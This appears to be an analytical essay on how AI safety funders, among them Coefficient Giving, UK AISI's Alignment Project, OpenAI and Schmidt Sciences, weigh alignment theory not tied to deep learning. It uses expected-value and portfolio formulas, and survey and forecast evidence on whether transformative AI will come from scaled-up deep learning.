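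A funder can also address a shortage of expertise. Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews before its 2016 grant to MIRI, but it could hardly do so for every 300-word submission. To learn more about moonshots at lower cost, it offered planning grants of three or six months, during which applicants would write out their ideas and discuss them with advisers.

It had grounds to try, because it said it was "extremely far from certain" that existing research directions would be enough. It wrote that their assumptions might turn out to be wrong or even confused. It didn't say whether its doubts extended to the premise, and it hadn't said so in 2017 either, when it praised MIRI's research for being different.

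### The Alignment Project asks by discipline

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) organised its funding call, the Alignment Project, differently. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The institute told researchers to go straight to their own field, and to apply with other ideas too if they saw a connection to preventing harm from misaligned AI. The Alignment Project deliberately concentrated on areas its organisers thought the AI safety community underrates.

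UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that a £27 million fund drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full proposals, and 60 received funding, at most 7.5 per cent of all applications.

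None of the five criteria mentions deep learning, but a reviewer could still give a theorem about ideal agents a low score for "actionability". The criteria therefore don't prove that such theory had an equal chance of funding. The research questions are better evidence of what the institute wanted to fund.

Most of UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is about neural networks. It includes questions about why certain batch sizes and learning rates work best, and whether the early stages of training fix a network's later tendencies. One question resembles Open Philanthropy's condition. The institute wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware of leading AI developers, instead of proofs about Solomonoff inductors, which are ideal predictors that no computer can run. A Solomonoff inductor considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter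 ones.

The same agenda has a section on agent foundations. Its suggested reading includes a 2016 paper by MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, very likely the one on logical induction. The institute observes that standard theories of ideal agents assume unlimited computing power, perfectly observed rewards or a clean boundary between the agent and its world. None of these assumptions holds for advanced AI systems that are part of the world and might rewrite their own code. The institute asks for a better theory of limited agents, which need not be neural networks.

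One of its open problems concerns regret, the reward that a learner misses because it doesn't know the best strategy from the start:

regret after T steps = total reward of the best strategy − total reward of the learner

If regret after T steps grows like the square root of T, the average loss per step shrinks like 1/√T. It might be 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000, so the learner gradually catches up. But in a world with a trap, one wrong action can reduce the learner's reward by one unit at every later step. Regret then grows in proportion to T, and the average loss never shrinks. For example, a learner that is locked out for good after one wrong password guess can't find the password by trial and error. The institute asks for an algorithm whose regret still grows more slowly than T in worlds with traps, even if the true world is not among the possibilities the learner considers.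 This matters for alignment because one catastrophic action can void a safety guarantee, whatever kind of system takes it.

The questions in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* are even less tied to neural networks. Many are about debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. In a recent variant, a "prover" makes claims and an "estimator" assigns probabilities to them. Its inventors proved that the prover's claims are correct most of the time when the two are in equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem applies to players with certain amounts of computing power, whether or not they are transformers.

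If training doesn't bring real networks close enough to equilibrium, the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to them. UK AISI asks learning theorists, in a different part of its agenda, to work out whether training has converged, and doesn't expect the complexity theorist to settle this. Each applicant therefore doesn't have to supply the link to deep learning, because another project in the same portfolio can.

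The two funders' standards differ most clearly for research on estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour, which both want to fund. Open Philanthropy wanted estimates checked against brute-force sampling. UK AISI is interested in practical methods too, but would welcome a "galactic algorithm", one that is efficient in theory but only on problems far larger than anyone will ever face.

UK AISI also has doubts about existing methods. It asks for "moonshots" on other ways to build and deploy advanced AI, because it is very uncertain whether existing approaches will succeed or keep working with more powerful systems. In its material on bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited time and computing power, it admits to "a lot of uncertainty" about how deep learning works and hence how it will continue to scale, but it doesn't put numbers on either uncertainty.

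Three of the grants show the range. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a replacement for the usual training algorithms. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let people predict which solution a network will reach. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues are working on rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. The Stanford project depends on neural networks, but much of the economics could apply to any system that adapts to its users.

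OpenAI added $7.5 million, about £5.6 million, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that progress towards AGI may depend on fundamental breakthroughs that change the alignment problem, so somebody should support research that would matter if today's dominant methods don't scale as expected. No other funder here states this reason so plainly. The money did not influence which projects the institute chose.

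For the fellowship it began for outside researchers in September 2026, however, OpenAI prefers work that is "empirically grounded", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). A funder can reasonably support both empirical work and more speculative theory if it leaves the latter to a partner with expert reviewers.

Theorists may not be able to apply for this kind of funding again soon. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to reopen applications in summer 2026. It later announced that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

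### Schmidt Sciences wants theory tested on frontier systems

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that also contributed to the Alignment Project, argues in its own funding call that developers of the most advanced AI work more like alchemists than scientists, because they add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that good properties emerge. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out research to explain why the resulting systems go wrong, to measure and prevent the failures, and to oversee systems that are better than people at a task.

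Schmidt Sciences treats theory mainly as something to test. On inductive biases, it asks which theoretical predictions hold in practice and where they fail. On oversight of superhuman systems, it notes that most work so far has been theoretical, and it wants to encourage experiments now that models are capable enough for them. Schmidt Sciences would therefore suit someone who wants to find out when existing debate protocols fail, while the Alignment Project might be a better fit for someone who has just invented a new one.

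No explicit rule requires theory to apply to deep learning. Schmidt Sciences accepts proposals that don't match its questions if they clearly serve the same scientific aims, and its list of excluded topics, which runs from policy work to product engineering, doesn't include theory. Still, the agenda's focus on frontier systems makes it an awkward fit for research on ideal agents. One question does extend beyond current designs: when do methods for shaping what a system learns keep working across different architectures, scales and ways of training? A good answer could remain useful if a laboratory replaced the transformer.

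The call also excludes projects that are only about interpretability, but Schmidt Sciences has a separate programme for those, so exclusion from one call is weak evidence of what a funder thinks of the work. However, the agenda mentions no such alternative for agent foundations.

### What Coefficient Giving has funded since

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave its biggest technical AI safety grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit built around theory. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, on the grant's size. Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, was UK AISI's chief scientist.

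Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million of the grant is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. The full $160 million is four times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on its whole 2025 call. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

Resolution's theory would probably have met the 2025 rule on language models, though indirectly. Resolution wants to prove that certain training methods make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data, but it doesn't aim to prove this for neural networks. Its theorists will make assumptions about how training behaves, and their colleagues will try to make real training match those assumptions as closely as they can. The Alignment Project's agenda divides the work in the same way, but Resolution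 will do both parts within one organisation. Resolution also expects that some deep ideas from agent foundations can be applied to existing language models, even if they weren't developed for that purpose.

The grant shows that Coefficient Giving will pay a great deal for theorems that aren't about neural networks, at least when the people who prove them work alongside people who train networks. It's weaker evidence about whether Coefficient Giving would fund theorists without such partners. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within the next few years, and the sooner it arrives, the less time anyone has to invent a replacement for deep learning. Coefficient Giving may also have made the grant as much because of the founders' reputations, or their plan to automate research with AI, as because of the kind of theory they do.

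No newer rule for theorists has replaced the 2025 one. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, opens without any condition on theory. More calls for research are likely. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice from a research training programme, invites fellows to help write them. Writing a typical section involves a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts, which is one way to fill gaps in the funder's staff's knowledge of agency. According to the notice, the team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. Either the $40 million call grew substantially or most of the money was awarded outside it, and in both cases the published rules are only a partial guide to what gets funded.

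None of these funders has published a probability that transformative AI will come from something other than scaled-up deep learning, and the closest any has come is a remark about uncertainty.

| Funder and programme | Strength of the requirement | Reason given | Stated probability of non-prosaic paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call, all areas | General rule: study language models or offer insights that plausibly transfer to them | Language-model agents might do most knowledge work within a few years | None; no one knows how long the trend will last |
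| Open Philanthropy, theory of inductive biases | Condition of eligibility: claims should hold for real networks, and the research could feasibly apply to language models | Theory should help predict what powerful AI systems will do | None |
| Open Philanthropy, agency and new approaches | Higher bar; ties to experiment preferred for agency, some real-world feedback expected for new approaches | Interest out of proportion to tractability, little clear progress on new approaches, lack of expertise to judge | None; "extremely far from certain" that current research is enough |
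| UK AISI, Alignment Project | No explicit condition; five general criteria | Alignment needs many disciplines, including underrated ones | None; "a lot of uncertainty" about how deep learning will scale |
| OpenAI, contribution to the Alignment Project | None of its own | Some research should matter even if today's methods don't scale as expected | None; AGI may depend on fundamental breakthroughs |
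| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 agenda | Strong focus on frontier systems, no explicit rule for theory | Nobody understands scientifically what makes AI systems trustworthy | None |
| Coefficient Giving, grant to Resolution | No announced condition on theory; part of the money depends on hiring and computing needs | Resolution's aim is greater confidence in alignment before superintelligence | None |

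## How confident must a funder be for the requirement to make sense?

Anyone can work out how confident a funder must be that advanced AI will be scaled-up deep learning to justify the requirement, given some assumptions about how useful each kind of theory is. A funder that only gives priority to theory that applies to deep learning needs much less confidence than one that excludes all other theory. Outsiders can't check whether these funders are confident enough to justify what they require.

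### Christiano's argument from a modest probability

In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano argued that the probability of prosaic AGI can be quite low and still justify making it a priority. He put the chance that people would build it at more than 10 per cent, and concluded that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

The figure rested partly on the record of the previous 30 years, in which learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against methods that required people to understand how thinking works. Christiano guessed that someone in 1990, if forced to describe concretely how AGI might work, could easily have assigned a probability of 10 to 20 per cent to the same cluster of ideas.

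A 10 per cent chance would normally be a weak reason to organise a research field around something, but Christiano thought other considerations made up for it. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps 10 times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later, roughly because each extra hour adds less when people have already done more work. He also thought that AI was much more likely to be prosaic if it came that soon. Finally, whatever AGI people eventually build will probably use many of the techniques that a prosaic system would, so researchers will have to deal with the problems those techniques cause either way.

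Christiano also thought that researchers could start immediately, because they already knew roughly what a prosaic system would look like. He gave a limit on how much they could gain by waiting for the details. If there are four equally likely designs, and each needs a completely different approach to alignment, researchers who pick one today have a one in four chance of being right. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make their work at most four times as productive. In general, it would multiply their productivity by at most 1/q, where q is the probability of the most likely design.

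The same limit is much less reassuring for AI that isn't prosaic. Nobody can list ideas that people haven't had yet, and the most likely one might have a probability of only 2 per cent. In that case, knowing in advance which idea is right could make the work up to 50 times as productive. This is a good argument against writing alignment theory for one imagined successor to deep learning, but a weaker one against agent foundations, which is supposed to hold for any reasoner.

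Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution. Strong evidence that prosaic AGI cannot be aligned would also be valuable, since it might lead AI researchers to take other approaches seriously or start to coordinate.

The essay is about what should come first. Christiano didn't suggest that funders should refuse to pay for anything else, and a subject can be a field's largest focus with 40 per cent of its money. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about money he had to give away, he expected to fund either researchers with unusual backgrounds or topics outside the typical research paradigms in machine learning. The note shows that he wasn't asking applicants to stay close to the mainstream, but it is only weak evidence that he wanted to fund theory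 with no link to deep learning, because an unusual way of training neural networks would also count as such a topic.

### The threshold for choosing between two proposals

Suppose a funder has money for one more proposal and two candidates. One theorist has shown a link to deep learning and the other hasn't. The choice depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability that the premise is true.
- G is how much more good the linked proposal would do than the unlinked one if the premise is true.
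- L is how much more good the unlinked proposal would do than the linked one if the premise is false.
- w is how many times more alignment work matters in futures where the premise is true. If w = 1, it matters equally in both.

On average, the linked proposal is better by

p × w × G − (1 − p) × L

and the funder should choose it when this is above zero. If G is positive, that happens when

p/(1 − p) > L/(wG)

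The left side is the odds that the premise is true, so a probability of 75 per cent gives odds of 3. Solving for p gives a threshold of L/(L + wG), which the table shows for some illustrative values. Nobody has measured these inputs, and the table is meant to show how much the threshold changes with them.

| | w = 1 | w = 2.5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is a fifth of G | 17% | 7% | 2% |
| L equals G | 50% | 29% | 9% |
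| L is five times G | 83% | 67% | 33% |

If the two theorists would help equally, each in their own future, and w is 1, the funder only has to think the premise more likely than not. If w is 10, the threshold drops to about 9 per cent, just below the 10 per cent that Christiano was willing to defend. But if the unlinked theory would help five times as much in its future as the linked theory would in its own, the funder has to be 83 per cent confident when w is 1, or 33 per cent when w is 10.

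If G is zero or negative and L is positive, no value of p is high enough to justify choosing the linked proposal. Someone who thinks a general theory of reasoning would help with neural networks at least as much as a theory written for them is in this position. If L is zero and G is positive, any value of p above zero is enough.

Christiano's remarks in an August 2019 interview, which the research group AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, bear on the size of L. He said that if AGI turned out not to be prosaic, his own approach might be "totally useless", or it might share subproblems with whatever solution people then needed. He leaned towards the second. Aligning expert systems seemed to him to involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. He also expected learning to play a part in powerful AI even if other techniques did too.

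Shared subproblems make L smaller, and so does the chance that unlinked theory won't fit the new kind of AI either. If a theory of ideal agents has only a one in ten chance of describing that AI, its expected value in that future is a tenth of what its author hoped for, even if linked work would be worthless there. But L grows if hardly anybody else is preparing for that future, because the first few researchers on a problem usually make the easiest progress.

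The funder also has to use the probability for the version of the premise that its requirement relies on. Suppose it gives the neural-network version 85 per cent and the language-model version 60 per cent, and the threshold is 67 per cent. It would then be right to prefer theory about neural networks in general, but not theory about language models in particular.

### Why a tenfold weight is generous

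The right-hand column of the table uses w = 10, which Christiano's factor of 10 doesn't support. He was comparing early AI with late AI. The formula requires a comparison between futures where the premise is true and futures where it is false, and both groups include some futures where AI arrives early and some where it arrives late.

To convert one into the other, count work as worth 10 if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late. Let a be the chance that AI comes early if the premise is true, and b the chance that it comes early if the premise is false. Then

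w = (1 + 9a)/(1 + 9b)

If a is 70 per cent and b is 20 per cent, w is about 2.6. It reaches 10 only if a is 100 per cent and b is zero. That would mean scaled-up deep learning is certain to succeed early if it succeeds at all, and nothing else can arrive early.

Christiano seems to have been unsure of the connection. In the AI Impacts interview, he said that learning AGI wouldn't be prosaic would change his views on timing a lot, depending on how he learned it, but that he had no strong view on whether he would then expect AGI sooner or later. If b can be as large as a, w is 1. His 15-year period ends in 2031, so a funder that applies the factor today has to decide whether "early" still means before then.

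Levin (2026), who works at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, offers a more recent set of weights. *Timelines to what?* proposes that people planning their work on AI should ask when the most important decisions about it will happen and how much influence they could have then. Levin multiplies the importance of decisions before 2029 by 3, leaves those from 2029 to 2036 unchanged, and divides those after 2036 by 3. The earliest period therefore gets nine times the weight of the latest, close to Christiano's ratio. The figures come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and Levin warns that they may be totally wrong.

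Levin applied the weights to estimates by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put 15 per cent of the important decisions before 2029 and 40 per cent after 2036. The weighting changes those shares to 44 per cent and 13 per cent. The same weights can give a value for w. Suppose that, if the premise is true, 40 per cent of what matters happens before 2029, 40 per cent from 2029 to 2036 and 20 per cent later, and that if it is false, the figures are 5, 35 and 60 per cent. Then w is about 2.4. These percentages are invented, but they would have to be very lopsided for w to get close to 9.

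Levin also discounts research aimed at late AI because researchers have to guess at a situation that may be quite unlike the present. This is a fair objection to unlinked theory too. But a funder that has already lowered L because the theory might not fit the new kind of AI would count that drawback twice if it also raised w for the same reason.

There is also an argument that w is below 1, at least for funders. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If it happens by 2027, people who can do the work will be scarce but money won't be, because new projects can't grow fast enough to use it. Forethought also estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future will be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable on average with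 the 2035 date than with the 2027 date, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a very small group to seize power. It concludes that researchers who can start today should concentrate on the earlier scenarios, whereas funders trying to prevent a takeover should think more about scenarios nearer 2035. Forethought cautions that a different date could have come out best if it had made the estimates on another day.

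Forethought points out that today's models learn from human writing and so pick up a good deal about human values, which may make them unusually easy to align. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games would lack this advantage. If deep learning on human text is the safer approach, more of the danger lies in futures where AI is built another way, and alignment work may be needed more there. But a game-playing system could still be a neural network, so this is a reason against requiring alignment theory to apply to language models, and it has little bearing on whether to require that it apply to neural networks. Forethought still thinks a takeover is less likely overall if AI comes later.

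A weight of 2 or 3 is much easier to defend than 10. With a weight of 2.5, a funder that thinks L equals G needs to be only 29 per cent confident in the premise to prefer the linked proposal, which is still a low bar.

### Dividing a budget

A large funder pays for hundreds of projects, so it also has to decide how much to spend on each kind. The first million dollars spent on a neglected subject can go to the best theorist with the best idea, while the hundredth million spent on a popular one goes to something much less promising.

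Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that in a field with many separate problems, the returns on funding are roughly logarithmic. Each doubling of the money adds about the same progress, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves about as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. One of his examples is medicine, where the number of drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while spending has grown exponentially.

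Suppose that both kinds of alignment theory work like this, and that each is useful only in its own future. The value of the whole budget is then

p × w × log(linked spending) + (1 − p) × log(unlinked spending)

With logarithmic returns, the good that one more dollar does is proportional to 1 divided by the amount already spent. The funder does best when the last dollar on each side does the same amount of good:

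pw/(linked spending) = (1 − p)/(unlinked spending)

The best share for unlinked theory is therefore

(1 − p)/(1 − p + pw)

If p is 90 per cent, the share is 10 per cent when w is 1, about 4 per cent when w is 2.5, and about 1 per cent when w is 10. These inputs are also illustrative.

If p is 90 per cent and w is 1, a funder choosing between two equally good proposals would always pick the linked one, because the threshold is only 50 per cent. With the same beliefs, it should still spend a tenth of its budget on unlinked proposals. The threshold assumes that G and L are fixed, but they change as the funder spreads money across a portfolio. Each extra linked project is a little less valuable than the one before, while the best unlinked project remains unfunded.

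The 10 per cent figure depends on assumptions that a critic could reasonably reject. If doubling unlinked research achieves only half as much in the future it is meant for as doubling linked research achieves in its future, perhaps because the problems are harder, the share falls to about 5 per cent. The share also falls if linked work is useful in both futures, and rises if unlinked work is useful in both.

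The shape of the returns matters even more. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* gives a rough example in which 10 times as much money in one area does twice as much good. If that held at every scale and for both kinds of theory, the best share at p = 90 per cent and w = 1 would be about 4 per cent. Cotton-Barratt also mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones, where four times the input gives twice the output. If both kinds of theory followed the square-root pattern, the share would be about 1 per cent. When returns fall more slowly, there is a stronger case for concentrating the money, because the larger programme stays productive for longer as its funding grows.

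None of these curves gives a share of zero, partly because they all imply that the first dollar in an empty field is enormously productive, but in practice a grant too small to pay one theorist for a few months achieves nothing. So the formula can't prove that every funder should spend something on unlinked theory, but it does show that doing so is compatible with strong confidence in the premise.

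The current split matters as well as the ideal one. Suppose p is 95 per cent, w is 1 and funders already spend 99 dollars on linked theory for every dollar on the rest. The next dollar is worth 0.95/99, or about 0.0096, on linked theory and 0.05/1, or 0.05, on the rest. It does about five times as much good on the rest, even though the funder thinks the premise is 19 times likelier to be true than false. If w is 10 instead, the next dollar does only about half as much good on the rest as on linked theory. The two are equal when w is a little above 5.

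The amounts in these formulas are the combined spending of all funders. A small donor can therefore sensibly give all of their donations to unlinked theory if they think it gets too little, or none if they think it gets too much. Coefficient Giving has less freedom because it supplies so much of the total that its choices largely determine the split.

A strict eligibility rule needs a further assumption, because proposals of the same kind differ so much in quality. Suppose p is 90 per cent and w is 1, and the weakest linked project that a funder supports would do 10 units of good if the premise is true and none otherwise, for an expected value of 9. Suppose also that one of the excluded proposals is a theory that would do 100 units of good if the premise is false and none otherwise, for an expected value of 10. A funder that scored both would choose the excluded theory, but under the strict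 rule it would never read that proposal. To justify the rule by expected value alone, the funder has to believe that the best proposal it turns away is worse than the worst one it accepts, or that finding the exceptions costs more than they are worth.

### The case for a portfolio

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna made a non-mathematical case for spreading funding across different approaches. She sorted research groups partly by how similar they expected future AI to be to existing systems. Those who expect similarity tend to test current systems, and those who don't tend to work from first principles. She argued that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Her main example was MIRI. Its work was controversial, but she thought it was useful because it relied on a combination of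 assumptions that no other group was exploring.

Krakovna also pointed out gaps that don't fit clearly on either side. Few people were studying AI systems only moderately similar to today's, systems made of many separately trained parts, or less popular methods such as evolution strategies, in which a program makes random changes to an agent and keeps the ones that work. A funder that sorts proposals only by whether they are linked to deep learning could fund work on both sides and still miss these gaps.

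A funder can use her test to decide which assumptions deserve some support, but not how much. If "reasonable" means a probability of at least 1 per cent, a portfolio could contain dozens of assumptions, and funding them all equally would be a mistake. The share formula can determine how much each should get, if somebody is willing to estimate its probability.

Coefficient Giving accepts a version of the argument when it divides money between causes such as global health and animal welfare. Its *Worldview Diversification* explains that philanthropists have no equivalent of going bankrupt, so they have less reason than investors to hedge for its own sake. But each area has a limited number of excellent opportunities, so spreading the money can do more good in total if returns fall quickly enough compared with the funder's confidence that one area is best. Coefficient Giving's main reason for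 dividing its money is that the moral outlooks behind these causes may have no common scale. That reason doesn't apply to a disagreement about how people will build AI, but the argument from diminishing returns applies well.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a related argument based on uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. His median date is 2038, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away. He notes that nine years earlier there were no transformers or large language models, and that another nine years could bring similar changes to the core technology. He concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be less keen on approaches tailored to today's world, and he lists foundational research among the activities that take years to produce benefits. Ord recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for early AI,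 but he suspects that people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and be betting on it. Levin considered the same question and wasn't sure that the field's allocation was far wrong.

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could be useful if AI arrives early, because people could hand it to AI systems capable of continuing the research. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. His argument answers critics of slow theoretical work, who often say that researchers won't finish it in time. If Nesov is right, unlinked theory keeps some of its value even when the premise is true and AI comes soon, so G is smaller than it looks. The AI would still have to be trustworthy enough to do alignment research, and somebody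 would have to check its results.

### What a small share costs

One reply is that a share of 1 or 2 per cent may not be worth the trouble of spending well, because people who can judge the proposals are scarce. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, and Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If the team hires one person fewer, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, likewise reports that funders are missing good grants because they have too few grantmakers.

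As a rough calculation from those figures, suppose that unfamiliar theory is so slow to assess that giving away an extra $10 million of it takes one grantmaker a full year, in which the same person could have made $30 million of ordinary grants. Assume, as before, that p is 95 per cent, w is 1, returns are logarithmic, and 1 per cent of the $1 billion, or $10 million, already goes to unlinked theory. The extra theory then does about a fifth more good than the ordinary grants. If the grantmaker could have made $100 million of ordinary grants instead, or if w is 2.5, the theory does at most about half as much good as they would. The calculation understates the case for theory because the ordinary grants are mostly delayed, not lost. It is also crude, because Coefficient Giving's billion pays for a lot besides alignment research. Still, it shows that the time needed to judge proposals can cancel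 a fivefold advantage per dollar.

A funder can reduce that burden. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post said the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers for a month or two to direct millions of dollars. Muehlhauser had doubts about some of that fund's choices and wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made them. He said most of his own team's new staff time would probably go into planning strategy and finding founders for new organisations, which takes far longer than responding to applications. But a small theory programme would mostly involve responding to applications. A funder can also make one large grant to an institution that knows the subject, as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI, or contribute to a fund that has its own reviewers. Krakovna mentions a lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter. Reviewers would then not have to rank theories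 they only half understand, but they would still need enough expertise to run the filter.

Another reply is that good researchers are scarce. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote before the 2025 call that a shortage of grantmakers had held the programme back, but added that when colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent projects were ready to start. If talented people are the limit, each theorist who spends five years on ideal agents may mean one fewer researcher working on the systems that companies are building.

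This is a loss only if the theorist would otherwise have done the linked work, and done it well. Some mathematicians would switch to neural networks for a grant, but others would go back to number theory or take a job in finance. If a funder has more money than good projects, which Forethought expects to happen if AI comes very soon, rejecting a competent theorist saves money the funder has no better use for. In that case, the shortage of people is a reason to fund more of those available.

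The last reply is that theory about future AI is very hard to prove wrong. Whenever it yields nothing useful about current systems, its author can reply that it was never meant for them. Dewey faced this problem when he assessed HRAD. A funder that reserves 5 per cent of its budget for such work could spend ten years paying for a great deal of elegant mathematics and still be unable to tell whether any of it matters. Requiring a link to deep learning is an easy way to avoid this, and applicants can understand the requirement without guessing at the reviewers' taste.

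A funder can hold this view whatever it thinks of the premise, since untestable work would be just as worrying if p were 50 per cent. The rule is also a blunt way to address the worry. A theorist can make a very specific claim without mentioning neural networks, such as that an algorithm will limit its losses in worlds with traps. Other mathematicians can check the proof, though not whether the next kind of AI will meet its assumptions. But a theorem about infinitely wide networks has much the same weakness, and it would satisfy a rule that required only a link to deep learning.

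## How likely is transformative AI to come from scaled-up deep learning?

The first transformative AI will probably be a large neural network. It is less certain that people will build it without a qualitatively new idea, and less certain still that it will be a language model much like today's. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, about three quarters doubted that scaling current approaches would lead to AGI. This is consistent with the first claim, because someone can doubt that and still expect AGI to come from deep learning of some kind, which is a much broader category.

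### Surveys and forecasts

AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of their field. Seventy-six per cent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI, a result Teun van der Weij highlighted on the forum LessWrong. About 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies. Academics see less of what the leading companies have built but not released, though they also have less money at stake in the success of scaling.

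The 76 per cent is a share of people, so it doesn't mean AGI has a 24 per cent chance of coming from current approaches. If 76 people out of 100 put the chance at 30 per cent and the other 24 put it at 70 per cent, the average estimate is about 40 per cent.

The wording matters more, because AAAI asked about AGI, which is a higher bar than transformative AI. It also asked about current approaches in general, so respondents weren't judging language models alone. But a new architecture or training method would not count as a current approach, even if it were a neural network. According to the news site The Decoder, the 24 researchers behind the report thought that existing systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously, lack humanlike memory for events, and reason poorly about causes. Many researchers hope to fix these faults with different neural networks. Someone who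 expects them to succeed would have answered "unlikely" and still agreed with the neural-network version of the premise.

Matthew Barnett's question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, is much closer to that version. In October 2024 the median of 267 forecasters was 95 per cent and the mean was 84.8 per cent. The gap means that a minority gave very low numbers. For example, 85 per cent of the forecasters might have said 95 per cent while the rest averaged about 27 per cent. The difference could matter to a funder whose threshold is 83 per cent, the highest of those worked out above, because the median is 12 points above that threshold and the mean is less than 2 points above it.

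These forecasters chose to take part, and their 95 per cent estimate has no track record behind it because nobody can score it until AGI exists. The phrase "based on" is also vague. *For the Record (2023)*, a LessWrong post from the weeks after ChatGPT's release, predicts that the first superintelligence will not use deep learning even as a component. By the post's own rule, a few neural layers that process images would prove the prediction wrong. A system that plans by proving theorems and uses a neural network only to see would therefore refute the post, but few people would call it scaled-up deep learning, and a theory of how networks generalise would explain how it sees but not how it plans.

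The two sets of answers are compatible because AAAI's respondents were mostly judging something like the no-new-ideas version of the premise, while the Metaculus forecasters were judging the neural-network version. Neither group gave a probability for the language-model version, but anyone who doubts that current approaches can reach AGI must also doubt that a slightly better language model will.

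### Which way past forecasts erred

AI researchers have recently been poor at predicting what current methods would achieve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

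The biggest forecasting misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. He had given this only a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94 per cent that September.

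The AAAI respondents who doubted in early 2025 that current approaches would go much further probably belonged to the same profession as the people who said 2054, and may have had the same intuitions, which is a reason to give the AAAI survey less weight. But the two questions differ, because forecasters can underestimate how fast a method will improve and still be right about where it will stop. Todd's own error was partly about speed. He had not been sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also misread small benchmark scores. When a score grows by a steady percentage, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

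Todd's record also supports the premise more directly. In March 2025 he predicted that initial training on text, reinforcement learning, more computation when the model answers, and better software around the model would all continue to produce progress through 2028, and so far they have.

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Because transformative AI is defined by effects on that scale, their absence weakens the case for treating the surprises in mathematics as proof that the premise will come true soon.

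### What the test results add

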